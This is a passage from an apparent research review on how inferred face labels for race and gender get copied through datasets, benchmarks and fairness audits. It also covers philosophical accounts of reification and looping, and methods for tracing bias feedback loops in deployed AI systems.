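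In the resulting 87,632 question-and-answer pairs, the ethnicity labels came before the reasons given for them, but the answers read as if a model had worked out each person's ethnicity from the face. One answer cites a young boy's nose and "almond-shaped eyes" as characteristic of East Asian ethnicity. It then mentions "the ethnic identification provided", a trace of the earlier label.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel trained three sizes of an existing model on these pairs. Accuracy on benchmark questions about age, gender and race fell from 42.5 to 40.7 per cent for the smallest model, stayed at 65.2 for the middle one and rose from 70.7 to 71.4 for the largest. The training evidently did little to change which labels the models chose. It may have changed how they justify a label, which a multiple-choice test can't measure.

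### The label as an answer key

That experiment used FaceXBench, a benchmark that Narayan, VS and Patel (2025) built by turning 25 public datasets into multiple-choice questions. Its questions about race and gender come from FairFace and UTKFace. Narayan and colleagues describe their sources as "manually annotated" and contrast them with benchmarks whose ground truth came from AI. For UTKFace the contrast is misleading, because the DEX algorithm estimated the labels and a person only checked them.

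People scored 72.3 per cent on the benchmark's questions about age, gender and race, while the best specialised vision models scored 84.3. Some of the questions are hard for people, such as counting how many faces in a group are in a given age range. But the specialised models may also have learned labelling patterns specific to these datasets, which people have no way of knowing. A higher score means closer agreement with the stored labels, not necessarily better judgement.

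*FairLens* (2026) uses UTKFace's labels to test whether vision-language models treat groups differently, combining 1,505 of the faces with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. *FairLens* acknowledges that it inherits UTKFace's two genders and its mixed "Other" category. The labels only sort faces into groups, so a wrong label makes the comparison less accurate but doesn't cause a model's answer to be marked wrong.

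Researchers often justify a set of labels by its agreement with another set. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) justifies using the FairFace classifier by its 97.17 per cent accuracy on CelebA's gender labels. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) instead uses models to support human labels. It had 66 paid annotators label faces, scored four commercial models against those labels, and took the results as evidence that the labels were reliable. Both comparisons are reasonable checks for gross mistakes, but neither includes the judgement of the people in the photographs.

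Researchers can also justify their choice of classifier by its popularity. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses the FairFace classifier to label generated faces partly because earlier studies had widely used it. The researchers also tested it on separate face photographs and found no pattern of errors that could explain their main results.

Agreement between related models can be misleading. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) tested a model that outlined vertebrae and discs in 76 MRI scans of the neck. They scored its outlines from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference. The same outlines averaged 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against those of a second model, which had learned from some of the same expert data. The two models shared errors that comparing them with each other couldn't reveal.

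The choice of reference also changed the fairness result. None of 63 tests found a significant difference between groups of patients when the reference was the experts' outlines, but 11 did when it was the second model's, all of them for age. The gap between age groups had shrunk from 2.7 to 0.6 points, but scores within each group varied only about a quarter as much, so the smaller gap was statistically significant. Most face datasets have no equivalent of the experts' outlines unless the people in them have described themselves.

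### Counting copies as witnesses

Suppose a labeller calls 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men "female". The label then multiplies the odds that a person is a woman by

P("female" | woman) / P("female" | man) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

One such label justifies moving from even odds to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. If five labellers judged the face independently and all answered "female", the odds would be 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

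Now suppose that the other four labels are copies of the first. A copy of a "female" label reads "female" whether the person is a woman or a man, so the odds that the person is a woman stay at 4 to 1. One in five people with these labels would be a man, but someone who treated the copies as independent would expect about one in a thousand.

Many real cases fall in between. If each later labeller copies the first label with probability c and otherwise judges independently, each further "female" multiplies the odds by

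[c + (1 − c) · 0.8] / [c + (1 − c) · 0.2].

| Chance that a later label is a copy | Factor for each later label | Odds after five matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | about 20 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.07 | about 5 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 4 to 1 |

The race label for one UTKFace photograph could appear in the file name, in FaceXBench's answer key and in the groups of *FairLens*, but all three would repeat a single estimate. The human check adds some evidence. If the checker saw the estimate first, though, the check adds less than a fresh judgement would, because people tend to move towards a machine's answer.

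Models can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. If three vision-language models were independent and each as reliable as the labeller above, their agreement on a label would justify odds of 64 to 1 in its favour. But models that learned from similar web pictures are probably not independent, so their agreement should count for less.

When the source of a label is lost, the label looks more certain than it is. Without a record of where five matching labels came from, nobody can tell whether they represent five judgements or one. Errors also become harder to correct. If AICIP changed a label in UTKFace, the old one would remain in every existing copy, and the people using those copies might not know where it came from.

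### People without a category

Every classification scheme has people who don't fit it, and dataset creators often give them the nearest label. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that people of Middle Eastern and North African descent are counted as White in US data, although many don't see themselves that way. An audit that looks only at the average for the "White" category could then miss problems that affect them, as it could for any small group within a category.

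An "Other" category avoids a false label but groups people who may have little in common. In the UTKFace dataset, it includes Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people. Some dataset creators leave out people who are hard to classify, for example by keeping only faces with unanimous labels. This can make a classifier look more accurate than it is, because the test set lacks the difficult faces. Among the papers Abdu and colleagues reviewed, 24 used specific racial categories, and only three of those explained how they classified multiracial people. One put them in "mixed", one put them in "other" and one excluded them.

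UTKFace records each person's gender in the file name as 0 or 1, so even a careful annotator cannot label a non-binary person correctly. A benchmark built on the dataset marks a model correct for repeating that digit, so its accuracy figures can't reveal the mistake. Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, trace such problems to a default assumption in AI research that identity is discrete and fixed.

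Mickel also tested how the choice of groups affects a model, using records of US defendants from the dataset associated with COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. She trained simple classifiers on different combinations of racial groups, without giving them race as an input. Overall accuracy varied only from 67.4 to 68.0 per cent, but the share of Black defendants who were wrongly predicted to reoffend, among those who didn't, ranged from 34.8 to 41.6 per cent.

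For Hispanic defendants, accuracy ranged from 61.8 to 64.7 per cent. The published rates imply that the test set contained only 102 of them, so this difference amounts to three people. The figures for Black defendants are more reliable because they imply a larger group, of about 300. The experiment changed who was in the training data but did not change anyone's label, so it shows the effect of leaving groups out rather than of misclassifying people.

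### What honest labels for an audit require

Without demographic labels, an auditor can't compare how a system treats different groups. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of early COVID-19 records in the United States, where state and local authorities often left out race, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities were. Ignoring race also doesn't prevent discrimination, because a system can infer race from other information.

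Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways of getting labels. People's own answers are probably the most accurate, but many people decline to give them. Human labellers can fill in the gaps, but they cost more and make more errors. Inference by a model is cheap and common but the most likely to be inaccurate. The best choice depends on what an auditor wants to know. A label for perceived race or gender may be the right one for testing whether a system discriminates by appearance, but it is a poor substitute for people's own answers when testing whether the system misgenders people.

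Inferred labels can still be useful if the auditor knows how often they are wrong. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) assumes that the chance of error is the same for everyone in an inferred group. Suppose an auditor sorts people into two groups, and 10 per cent of each really belong in the other. If the true rates at which the groups see a job advert are r₁ and r₂, the measured gap is

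(0.9r₁ + 0.1r₂) − (0.1r₁ + 0.9r₂) = 0.8(r₁ − r₂).

A true gap of 20 points would be measured as 16, and dividing 16 by 0.8 would recover the true figure. The correction fails if the system treats the misclassified people differently from the rest of their true group. For example, a face-recognition system might work worst for short-haired women, whom the labeller mistakes for men.

A label should describe what somebody observed. Girrbach and colleagues call their labels "perceived" gender and race, and allow "unclear" as an answer. Their race classifier chose "unclear" more often than the human judges did. Their gender classifier, however, sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

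The label also needs a record of its source. Juni and colleagues recommend that datasets mark which labels came from experts and which from models. Mickel lists questions for dataset creators, including who decided each person's category, whether a person could have more than one, and whom the scheme might hide. When she applied these questions to the COMPAS data, she couldn't find out who had decided the defendants' race.

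Auditors also have to disclose gaps in the labels. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that missing labels can change which remedy an audit recommends. It proposes nine items for auditors to report so that readers can distinguish the effect of missing labels from the audit's ordinary variation.

These records help later users only if they stay with the label when someone copies it. For a face, they could include the name of the model, its score, whether a human checker saw that score, and whether the person in the picture was asked. UTKFace's file names already include a seventeen-digit timestamp, so they could also include a short code for the source of each label.

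## What representation and reification mean

Even a complete record of who assigned each label would not settle whether a dataset represents people well or whether it should sort them into those categories at all.

### Two senses of representation

A sample represents a population statistically if it resembles that population in some respect, such as the share of women. A picture or caption represents a group by depicting it in a certain way. Katzman and colleagues describe ways of measuring fairness in image tagging that roughly match these two senses of representation. Some researchers compare each social group's share of a dataset with a reference distribution, usually equal shares. Others compare the tags on pictures of different groups, and object to differences even when every tag is correct.

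Suppose that 40 per cent of a country's surgeons are women. A dataset of 1,000 photographs of surgeons, 400 of them women, matches the population. If the men's captions mention operations and the women's mention smiles, the dataset is good in the statistical sense but bad in the depictive sense. A dataset of 950 men and 50 women whose captions all describe the surgeons' work is bad in the statistical sense but good in the depictive sense. The statistical test uses P(group), and the depictive test uses P(description | group).

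Every photograph has many true descriptions, and whoever writes the caption chooses among them, so better sampling doesn't fix the captions. For this reason, Katzman and colleagues distinguish object recognition, which should find everything in the picture, from tagging, which picks out what matters. They imagine a picture of women marching for the vote that is tagged "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are accurate but leave out why the women were there.

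Making the tags equal isn't always right either. A developer could ensure that pictures of Black and white football players receive the same mix of tags, but Katzman and colleagues point out that this can hide how race affects the players' lives. Representation in the depictive sense therefore requires a judgement about what is worth saying, which can't be reduced to a target percentage. In a feedback loop, a developer who adds generated pictures of a group whose share of the data is shrinking may restore that share but repeat the way the generator depicts the group.

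Both tests use groups that are already defined. Someone has to decide who is a woman before anyone can count the women or compare their captions with the men's, and reification concerns that decision.

### What kind of mistake reification is

The philosophers and sociologists who developed the idea of reification disagree about what goes wrong when something is reified, so they would find different faults in a label such as "female" that an algorithm guessed from a photograph and later datasets copied.

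The most general account comes from the mathematician and philosopher Whitehead (1925), who in *Science and the Modern World* named the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", the error of "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". His main example was seventeenth-century physics, which treated matter as bits of stuff and described each bit by its location at a given moment. This description leaves out colour, sound and scent, as well as any connection with other times and places. Whitehead admired the scheme as a research tool, but its enormous success encouraged philosophers to mistake it for a full description of nature.

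By this account, it is acceptable to record a face as a 1 for "female", as UTKFace does. "You cannot think without abstractions," Whitehead wrote, and he asked only that people keep revising them. A researcher makes an error by treating the 1 as a complete answer and forgetting what it leaves out, such as how sure the labeller was and what the person would have said if asked. High benchmark scores can encourage this error, as successful predictions did in physics.

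In *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*, the Marxist philosopher Lukács (1923) described a more specific kind of reification. He argued that under capitalism "a relation between people takes on the character of a thing" and acquires a "phantom objectivity". He built on Marx's analysis of commodities. The price of a coat looks like a property of the coat, but it depends on how people organise and exchange their work. Individuals can learn the laws of the market and profit from them, but they can't change them alone, so the laws seem like forces of nature.

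A face label can also conceal a relation between people. Someone wrote a list of categories, someone else paid workers to apply it, and the person in the photograph usually had no say. In the finished dataset, the label looks like a property of the face. Lukács also observed that as factories divided work into smaller tasks, the workers' human qualities came to seem "mere sources of error". Dataset creators take a similar attitude to annotators when they discard labels that aren't unanimous.

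Lukács probably would not have expected better documentation to solve this, because he traced the illusion to the way a whole society organises production. His account fits paid annotation well, but it explains less about the categories, many of which governments created to decide matters such as citizenship.

The sociologists Berger and Luckmann (1966) describe reification in *The Social Construction of Reality* as a kind of forgetting. People create institutions and then experience them as something outside themselves, which Berger and Luckmann call objectivation and consider normal. Reification is the extreme case, in which people mistake their own products for "facts of nature, results of cosmic laws, or manifestations of divine will". For example, a couple can accept that marriage has rules they can't change by themselves and still know that people made those rules. They reify marriage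 if they forget that people made them.

People can also reify identities. In Berger and Luckmann's example, an antisemite and a Jewish person may both treat the label "Jew" as the whole of what someone is, although the antisemite values it negatively and the Jewish person positively.

By this definition, a researcher reifies the "female" label by forgetting that somebody assigned it and could have chosen a different label or used other categories. Copying the label isn't in itself a mistake. A dataset can't reify anything, because reification is a state of mind, but leaving out who assigned the labels makes it easier for researchers to forget that somebody did.

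Berger and Luckmann believed that people begin with a reified view of the social world and only later learn to see through it. Contact between societies that used to be separate is one thing that helps. Comparing datasets can have a similar effect. Khan and Fu's classifiers gave conflicting labels to Balochi and Filipino faces, which exposed labelling rules that someone working with a single dataset would have had little reason to notice.

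A category can keep its force even when the people who use it don't believe in it. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) cite research on psychiatrists who often don't believe in the categories of the official diagnostic manual but still use it to communicate with each other and with their accounting departments. They see classifications as part of society's infrastructure. Many other things depend on them, and people rarely notice them until they break down or someone contests them. They suggest that anyone who doubts the force of classifications try ignoring their own gender classification and using the nearest toilet.

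Elsewhere in the book, Bowker and Star call categories "historically situated artifacts" that people learn as members of a community. Each category favours some points of view and silences others, which Bowker and Star consider unavoidable but dangerous. Changing a category can also be expensive. In 1997, the US government decided to let people choose more than one race on official forms. Bowker and Star conservatively put the cost at several million dollars. Many civil-rights groups opposed the change because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy.

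Bowker and Star would look for the source of the problem in everything that depends on the recycled label. Girrbach and colleagues and *FairLens* both used categories known to be flawed, so the researchers hadn't forgotten that people made them. A record of each label's origin would help with the forgetting that worried Berger and Luckmann, but it wouldn't remove the practical reasons for reusing a flawed category, such as matching earlier work.

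### People who answer back

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people respond to being classified. In a looping effect, their response changes what members of the category are like, and the people who use the category then have to revise it.

Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, breaks one of Hacking's main examples, multiple personality, into steps. Psychiatrists introduced the diagnosis and treated certain patients accordingly. Some patients came to identify with it and acquired new characteristics. The number of personalities per patient, for instance, rose over the years. Psychiatrists then changed their beliefs about the condition to match. The symptoms and the suffering were real, but the patients might have developed different symptoms if psychiatrists had offered them a different diagnosis.

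People can also move away from a category. Some people called child abusers reject the label and change their behaviour so that it no longer applies. Outsiders can help change the category too, for example by campaigning for the law to treat child prostitution as a form of child abuse. Hacking concluded that the human sciences study "moving targets", whereas an electron does not change in response to what physicists call it.

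Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, agrees that people react to being classified but denies that their categories must therefore keep changing. A diagnosis of depression may well affect how a patient feels and behaves, but psychiatrists need to revise the diagnosis only if many patients change in the same way, and by enough to make the old description wrong. Tsou accepts that this happened with hysteria and multiple personality, but thinks it is much rarer than Hacking suggests.

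Tsou argues that categories with a biological basis can stay stable however people react to them. Someone with Down syndrome has an extra copy of chromosome 21 however the diagnosis affects their life. Tsou is answering the strong claim in Hacking's later work that kinds of people are always changing. He acknowledges that Hacking's original paper on looping effects made a more qualified claim.

Khalidi objects instead that looping doesn't require awareness or intention, and so isn't limited to human beings. Domesticated animals, which Tsou mentions, illustrate this. Breeders who choose puppies that fit a breed standard gradually change the breed without the dogs knowing anything about it, and may later rewrite the standard to suit the new dogs. If Khalidi is right, looping can't separate the human sciences from the natural ones.

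### When the data contain no answer

In a looping effect, people respond to a category, and the people who classify them then revise it. That revision may never happen in a data feedback loop. Suppose that a model that can only choose "male" or "female" labels a non-binary person's face "male". The person may object or change how they dress, but when a crawler collects their next photograph, a model with the same two labels still has to choose one of them. If they take the photograph down instead, the next dataset has one fewer example and still no correction.

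Many people in scraped datasets probably never find out how they were labeled, so they can't respond to the labels. In Tsou's terms, these datasets may involve feedback without looping, or no feedback at all. Hacking worried that a category could change too quickly for anyone to have stable knowledge of it. Recycled labels carry the opposite risk, that a category will stay the same while the people it describes change.

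Some evidence suggests that people's racial identities change. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, cite US survey research suggesting that people who lose their jobs or go to prison may afterwards describe themselves as belonging to a "darker" race. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, mention critics who attribute this finding to measurement error, but also a similar result from Hungary, where people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma if they were in economic hardship. A racial label stored ten years ago would not reflect any such change since then.

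Some loops do record people's responses. A borrower who defaults on an expensive loan, for example, changes the lender's data, but only through a variable the lender already recorded. Changing the categories themselves usually takes outside pressure. Gay and lesbian campaigners lobbied the American Psychiatric Association, which then stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness. Their campaign could succeed because one organisation controlled the manual, whereas no single organisation can withdraw a label that has spread through many datasets.

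### How AI researchers define the harm

Katzman and colleagues define "reifying social groups" as treating groups as "natural, fixed, or objective" when their boundaries are contested and changing. They think image taggers are especially likely to do this because the taggers assign tags from a preset list based on appearance. Tagging people as men or women relies on the beliefs that gender is visible and that there are only two genders.

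Unlike most faults in a model, reification can produce a perfect score. If a tagger appears to identify everyone's gender correctly from photographs, Katzman and colleagues treat that as a possible sign of reification, because appearance doesn't reveal everyone's gender. The test labels must have been based on the same assumption that it does.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a review of 172 articles and frameworks, uses the broader term "reifying essentialist social categories". The term applies whenever an algorithmic system assigns people to groups by narrow criteria and so reinforces the idea that human differences are inherent and unchanging. According to the review, this harm is especially likely when models or human raters judge people by their looks. Hand labelling can therefore contribute to it before anyone trains a model.

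A system that asks people to choose their own race from a list may reify race under one definition but not the other. It seems to fall outside the review's definition because it doesn't guess race from narrow criteria. Under Katzman and colleagues' definition, it could still reify race if it presented the list as a set of natural groups.

Both definitions depend on what people come to believe, but neither work tests whether using such systems makes people think of race or gender as more fixed. The experiments on image search and generated faces don't test this either. They measured beliefs and biases about groups, not beliefs about whether the groups are natural, so although the harm is plausible, its size is unknown.

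The obvious way for a developer to avoid reifying groups is to remove the tags that name them, but this can cause a different harm by erasing those groups. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends on the use. Removing some tags may be sensible on a social media site, but in a tool that describes pictures to blind people, leaving out who is in the picture may be worse than sometimes getting it wrong.

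### Whether to replace racial labels

Benthall and Haynes describe a similar dilemma about race. A system that ignores race will learn from a society where race already affects housing, education and income, and will reproduce the inequality. A system that uses racial labels to correct the inequality treats race as a simple fact about each person, although governments created the categories to give people unequal status. Benthall and Haynes argue that a racial label records "a particular event at a time, place, and context", and they want every label to come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances.

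They also propose a way to correct unfair systems without racial labels, by using groups inferred from segregation. The most basic measure of segregation, the dissimilarity index, needs the labels:

D = ½ · Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|,

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in district i, and W and B are the totals for all districts. If 80 per cent of white residents live in one of two districts and 80 per cent of Black residents live in the other, D is 0.6. It would be 0 if both groups were spread across the districts in the same proportions, and 1 if they never shared a district.

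Benthall and Haynes suggest that fairness methods could use computed groups in place of races. An algorithm would build these groups from features that lead people to ascribe a race to someone, such as appearance, social class and ancestry. It adds up the features for the residents of each district and finds the combination that varies most between districts, called the first principal component. It then scores each person on that combination and divides people into groups at a cut-off. Benthall and Haynes also sketch a version that uses social connections instead of districts.

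Suppose that 80 per cent of people in one district have darker skin and 70 per cent have low incomes, while in another district the figures are 20 and 30 per cent. The districts differ by 60 points on skin colour and 40 on income, so a person would score 0.6 for darker skin and 0.4 for a low income. A cut-off of 0.5 divides people purely by skin colour. At 0.3, lighter-skinned people with low incomes join the darker-skinned group, and at 0.8, only people with both features belong to it. The developer who picks the cut-off therefore still decides where the boundary lies, as someone writing a racial definition would.

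Benthall and Haynes hadn't implemented or tested the design. They suggest checking how well the inferred groups match racial labels, which would mean collecting the labels after all. If the groups didn't match, critics could say the method fails to address racial inequality. Benthall and Haynes reply that it might instead have found a form of segregation that nobody had recognised.

Hanna and colleagues agree that researchers have used racial categories too uncritically, but call replacing them "a grave error". People sort each other by race whether or not a dataset uses racial categories, so a substitute avoids the problem instead of measuring it. A measure based on where people live may also be of little use for studying courts or employers, where race works differently. People would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic-testing companies do with their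 ancestry estimates.

Hanna and colleagues argue for continuing to measure race, but not as a single fixed attribute. They adapt work by the sociologist Wendy Roth to distinguish several things that a "race" column might contain.

| What the label records | Usual way to measure it | Examples of what it can help to study |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity, in the person's own words | Open question | Voting, social networks |
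| The box a person ticks on a form | Question with fixed options | Population change, disease rates |
| The race others believe the person to be | Interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, segregation |
| The race the person thinks others see | Question about what most people assume | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance | Interviewer's judgement, or features such as skin colour | Discrimination |

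These can differ for the same person. Health researchers have found people whose own answer doesn't match their medical records. Which one a study uses can also change its results. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways of measuring race, each of which gave a different picture of social inequality. A label an annotator assigned from a photograph belongs in the third row of the table, and a model's label is at best an estimate of that label. Later users can't tell from the heading "race" which kind of label they have.

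Hanna and colleagues have the stronger case for measuring discrimination. If police stop a wealthy Black man in a mostly white suburb because of his race, a method based on segregation might group him with his white neighbours, and an audit using those groups could then miss the discrimination. The method might work better for directing resources to segregated districts, but someone would have to test it first.

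Hanna and colleagues don't think every study needs racial labels, however. They describe a review of predictive policing in 13 US jurisdictions. In nine of them, the system had used data from a period when the authorities were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. The researchers could identify this problem without assigning a race to anyone.

### Constructed but real

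Two US Supreme Court cases that Benthall and Haynes describe show how people can invent a category that has real effects. In 1922, the court ruled that Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, couldn't become a citizen because he was not Caucasian. In 1923, it ruled against Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, because he was not white, even though he was Caucasian. If the court was finding a natural boundary, it is hard to explain why it changed its test within a year. But both men lost their cases, and believing that whiteness was invented wouldn't have helped them.

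A constructed category can still be real. Hanna and colleagues call a category constructed when historical events and political power produced or shaped it and could have produced a different one. Berger and Luckmann likewise hold that the social world doesn't exist apart from the human activity that produces it, but that doesn't make it imaginary. Khalidi gives the example of capital, which couldn't exist if nobody bought or sold anything.

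Some philosophers are stricter and call a kind real only if it would exist without anyone thinking about it. Race fails this test, but so does capital. Khalidi doubts that the test can separate real kinds from unreal ones, because he thinks classification also changes many kinds that philosophers usually accept as real. Tsou thinks natural and invented categories differ in degree. An auditor can measure racial discrimination without settling this debate, because discrimination requires only that people act on racial categories.

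A label can be wrong even when the category is real. An algorithm may estimate that someone is female, and a checker may agree, when the person isn't a woman. The estimate also isn't evidence of how other people treat the person, unless it matches how those people see them. But if an employer or a police force acts on the estimate, it affects the person's life even if it is wrong. Anyone studying discrimination would then need to know both what the system estimated and what gender the person would have given.

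## How such loops are measured in deployed systems

Researchers who build a loop in the laboratory know which examples a model produced, but those studying a commercial system have to infer this, usually without seeing the training data.

### What a complete measurement needs

To show that a photo site's tagger made a later model more biased, a researcher would need to know four things: which tags the tagger produced, whether those tags entered a particular dataset, how biased a model trained on that dataset is, and how biased the same model would have been without the tags. If B(X) is the bias statistic of a model trained on dataset X, the loop's effect is

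B(H + S) − B(H + R),

where H is the material from people, S is the old model's output, and R is whatever the dataset would have contained instead.

It isn't obvious what R should be. It could be the tags that the photographs' owners would have typed themselves, but if they wouldn't have typed any, R is empty and the comparison dataset is smaller. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, which replaced real pictures with generated ones, settled this by assuming that people who publish generated pictures want the same kinds of picture as those already online and describe them in the same way. This holds every other source of bias constant, but real users may want something different.

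The comparison also needs several training runs on each side. Wang and Russakovsky found in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) that models that differ only in the random numbers used during training can be about equally accurate but differ considerably in bias. They also surveyed 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 reported a fairness result without error bars.

Outsiders can rarely measure the effect of recycled outputs on a later model. Many developers don't disclose their training data in detail. Even in a public dataset, it may be unclear whether an automatic tagger or a person labeled a doctor's photograph "nurse". Comparing two releases of a model doesn't isolate the effect either, since developers usually change other things too.

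### Linking a dataset to its models

Audits of public datasets can at least test whether a model's biases follow those of its data. The largest, by Girrbach and colleagues, covers LAION-400M, a 2021 dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures taken from Common Crawl. The researchers ran a program that draws a box around each person it detects, and got 277 million boxes. A human checked 200 of the pictures and found the boxes correct in 82.5 per cent. The researchers then dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. They used classifiers to label the remaining people, almost 200 million, by perceived gender and race.

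About 42 per cent of the boxes showed men and 35 per cent showed women. Among pictures whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share showing people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times their share of the whole dataset, and the share showing people labelled Black was about one and a half times theirs.

To link the data to models, Girrbach and colleagues used more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they calculated the share of pictures showing women, among those that had the word in the caption and showed only women or only men. They compared these shares with the biases of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, which score how well a text matches a picture. A model's bias for a word was the difference between its average scores for pictures of women and pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.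 They also had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures for each word and counted the women.

A straight line fitted to the data accounted for 57 to 71 per cent of the variation in CLIP's bias between words, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 63 and 64 per cent. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white.

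These percentages measure only how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope, so they don't show that the data caused 60 to 70 per cent of the bias. A model that doubled every imbalance in its data would score 100 per cent, even though half of its imbalance would be amplification. The Stable Diffusion result may also be somewhat too high. One of the three models that supplied gender labels for training the dataset's classifier also labelled the generated pictures, so the same mistakes could appear in both sets of labels.

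The audit is good evidence that a change in how often words and genders occur together in a dataset would carry over to a model trained on it. It can't show whether earlier models' outputs changed those frequencies, because few people were publishing generated pictures when LAION-400M was compiled, and the audit doesn't separate captions written by people from those written by software.

Comparing a model with its data also requires matching texts. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, which compared generated and training pictures of engineers, did the same for 62 occupations. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

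|G − 50| − |T − 50|.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts that don't mention gender | 4.35 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from the choice of captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68 per cent of female mechanics but 30 per cent of male ones, so the training pictures included many women that the prompt "mechanic" alone wouldn't be expected to produce. An auditor who ignored this could find amplification in every round of a loop even if the model added none.

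### Audits repeated over time

Repeated audits compare successive crawls, datasets or model versions. The studies of AI text in Common Crawl do this, but they count pages written by AI, not stereotypes. Girrbach and colleagues cite audits of stereotypes that compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, a successor with about two billion pairs. Bias was worse with the larger dataset, and models trained on it were more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals. These audits mainly tested whether more data would reduce bias. The datasets differ in size and content as well as date, so the increase in bias isn't evidence of feedback.

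Auditing the same dataset twice can be hard. LAION distributes links instead of pictures, and by September 2022 Girrbach and colleagues could recover only about nine tenths of the original image-text pairs. Someone who downloads the dataset now will get fewer, and the missing pictures may not be random.

The measuring tools also have to stay the same between audits, because a small change to a default setting could look like a trend. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined predictions from Zhao and colleagues' study of bias amplification, in which a model had labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men when the true figure was 71.2. They raised the score required for the label "man" until the percentages matched, and the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

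Comparing sites within each crawl would be more informative. Suppose that over three years, the share of nurses described as women rises by 5 percentage points on sites where AI text is common and by 2 points on sites where it is rare. The 3-point difference is a better estimate of AI's effect than the 5-point rise, because it removes changes that affected both kinds of site. It would still be misleading if the two groups would have diverged without AI, as the websites of small businesses and encyclopedias might.

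### Following a recognisable mistake

A tracer is an error so unusual that a researcher can recognise it wherever it appears. The best-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a scientific-sounding phrase that means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. Software used to digitise them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase later appeared in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

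To find out which language models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them passages from the original papers to complete. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce it, but GPT-3 consistently did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error. The researchers concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, based on what is known about the models' training data.

This is convincing evidence that a mistake can enter a model from its training data and persist in later ones, but weaker evidence of a feedback loop. A model that completes a passage from a 1950s paper may have memorised the faulty scan, and GPT-2 may have failed because it was too small to do so. Later models could have learned the phrase from the same scan rather than from earlier models' output. Demonstrating a loop would require evidence that a chatbot put the phrase into a new paper and that a later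 model learned it from there. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, and some screening tools treat it as a sign of AI writing, but a translation error can still produce it.

The phrase also becomes a less useful tracer as it becomes better known, because a new model could learn it from news articles about the mistake. A filter that removed every page containing the phrase would remove those articles too.

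AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks can be used to trace how generated images spread online. Snopes, a fact-checking site, investigated a picture of a blue-feathered chick that spread across social media in 2023. It found the picture in Adobe's stock library, correctly labelled as AI-generated, but people had shared it elsewhere as a photograph of a real bird. In October 2024, PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren't Happy* reported on a user's screenshot of a search for "baby peacock", in which only four of the fifteen results were real. PetaPixel repeated the search and also got several AI pictures. These reports document how generated pictures lost their labels and reached search results, where a crawler could find them. They don't establish whether the pictures entered a dataset or affected a later model.

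Even when a tracer reaches a model, its frequency in the output can be a poor guide to its frequency in the data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) tested a method for recovering the text used in a model's extra training on versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, trained on five sets of synthetic documents. An invented expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in the text recovered from all five. For one set, she was in 49 per cent of the recovered texts but only 0.5 per cent of the training documents. For the other four, her share of the recovered texts ranged from about a third of her share of the documents to roughly the same.

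Stereotypes are much harder to trace to model output than invented experts or nonsense phrases, because people produced stereotypes long before models did. If a new model defaults to male doctors, the default doesn't show whether it came from human writing or from an earlier model's output.

### The missing full trace

No published study seems to have traced a social bias from a named deployed system, through a dataset, into a named later model, and then compared that model with one trained without the system's outputs. Laboratory studies come closest to making this comparison. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, for example, varied the proportion of biased synthetic data in a training set, but it used data generated for the experiment.

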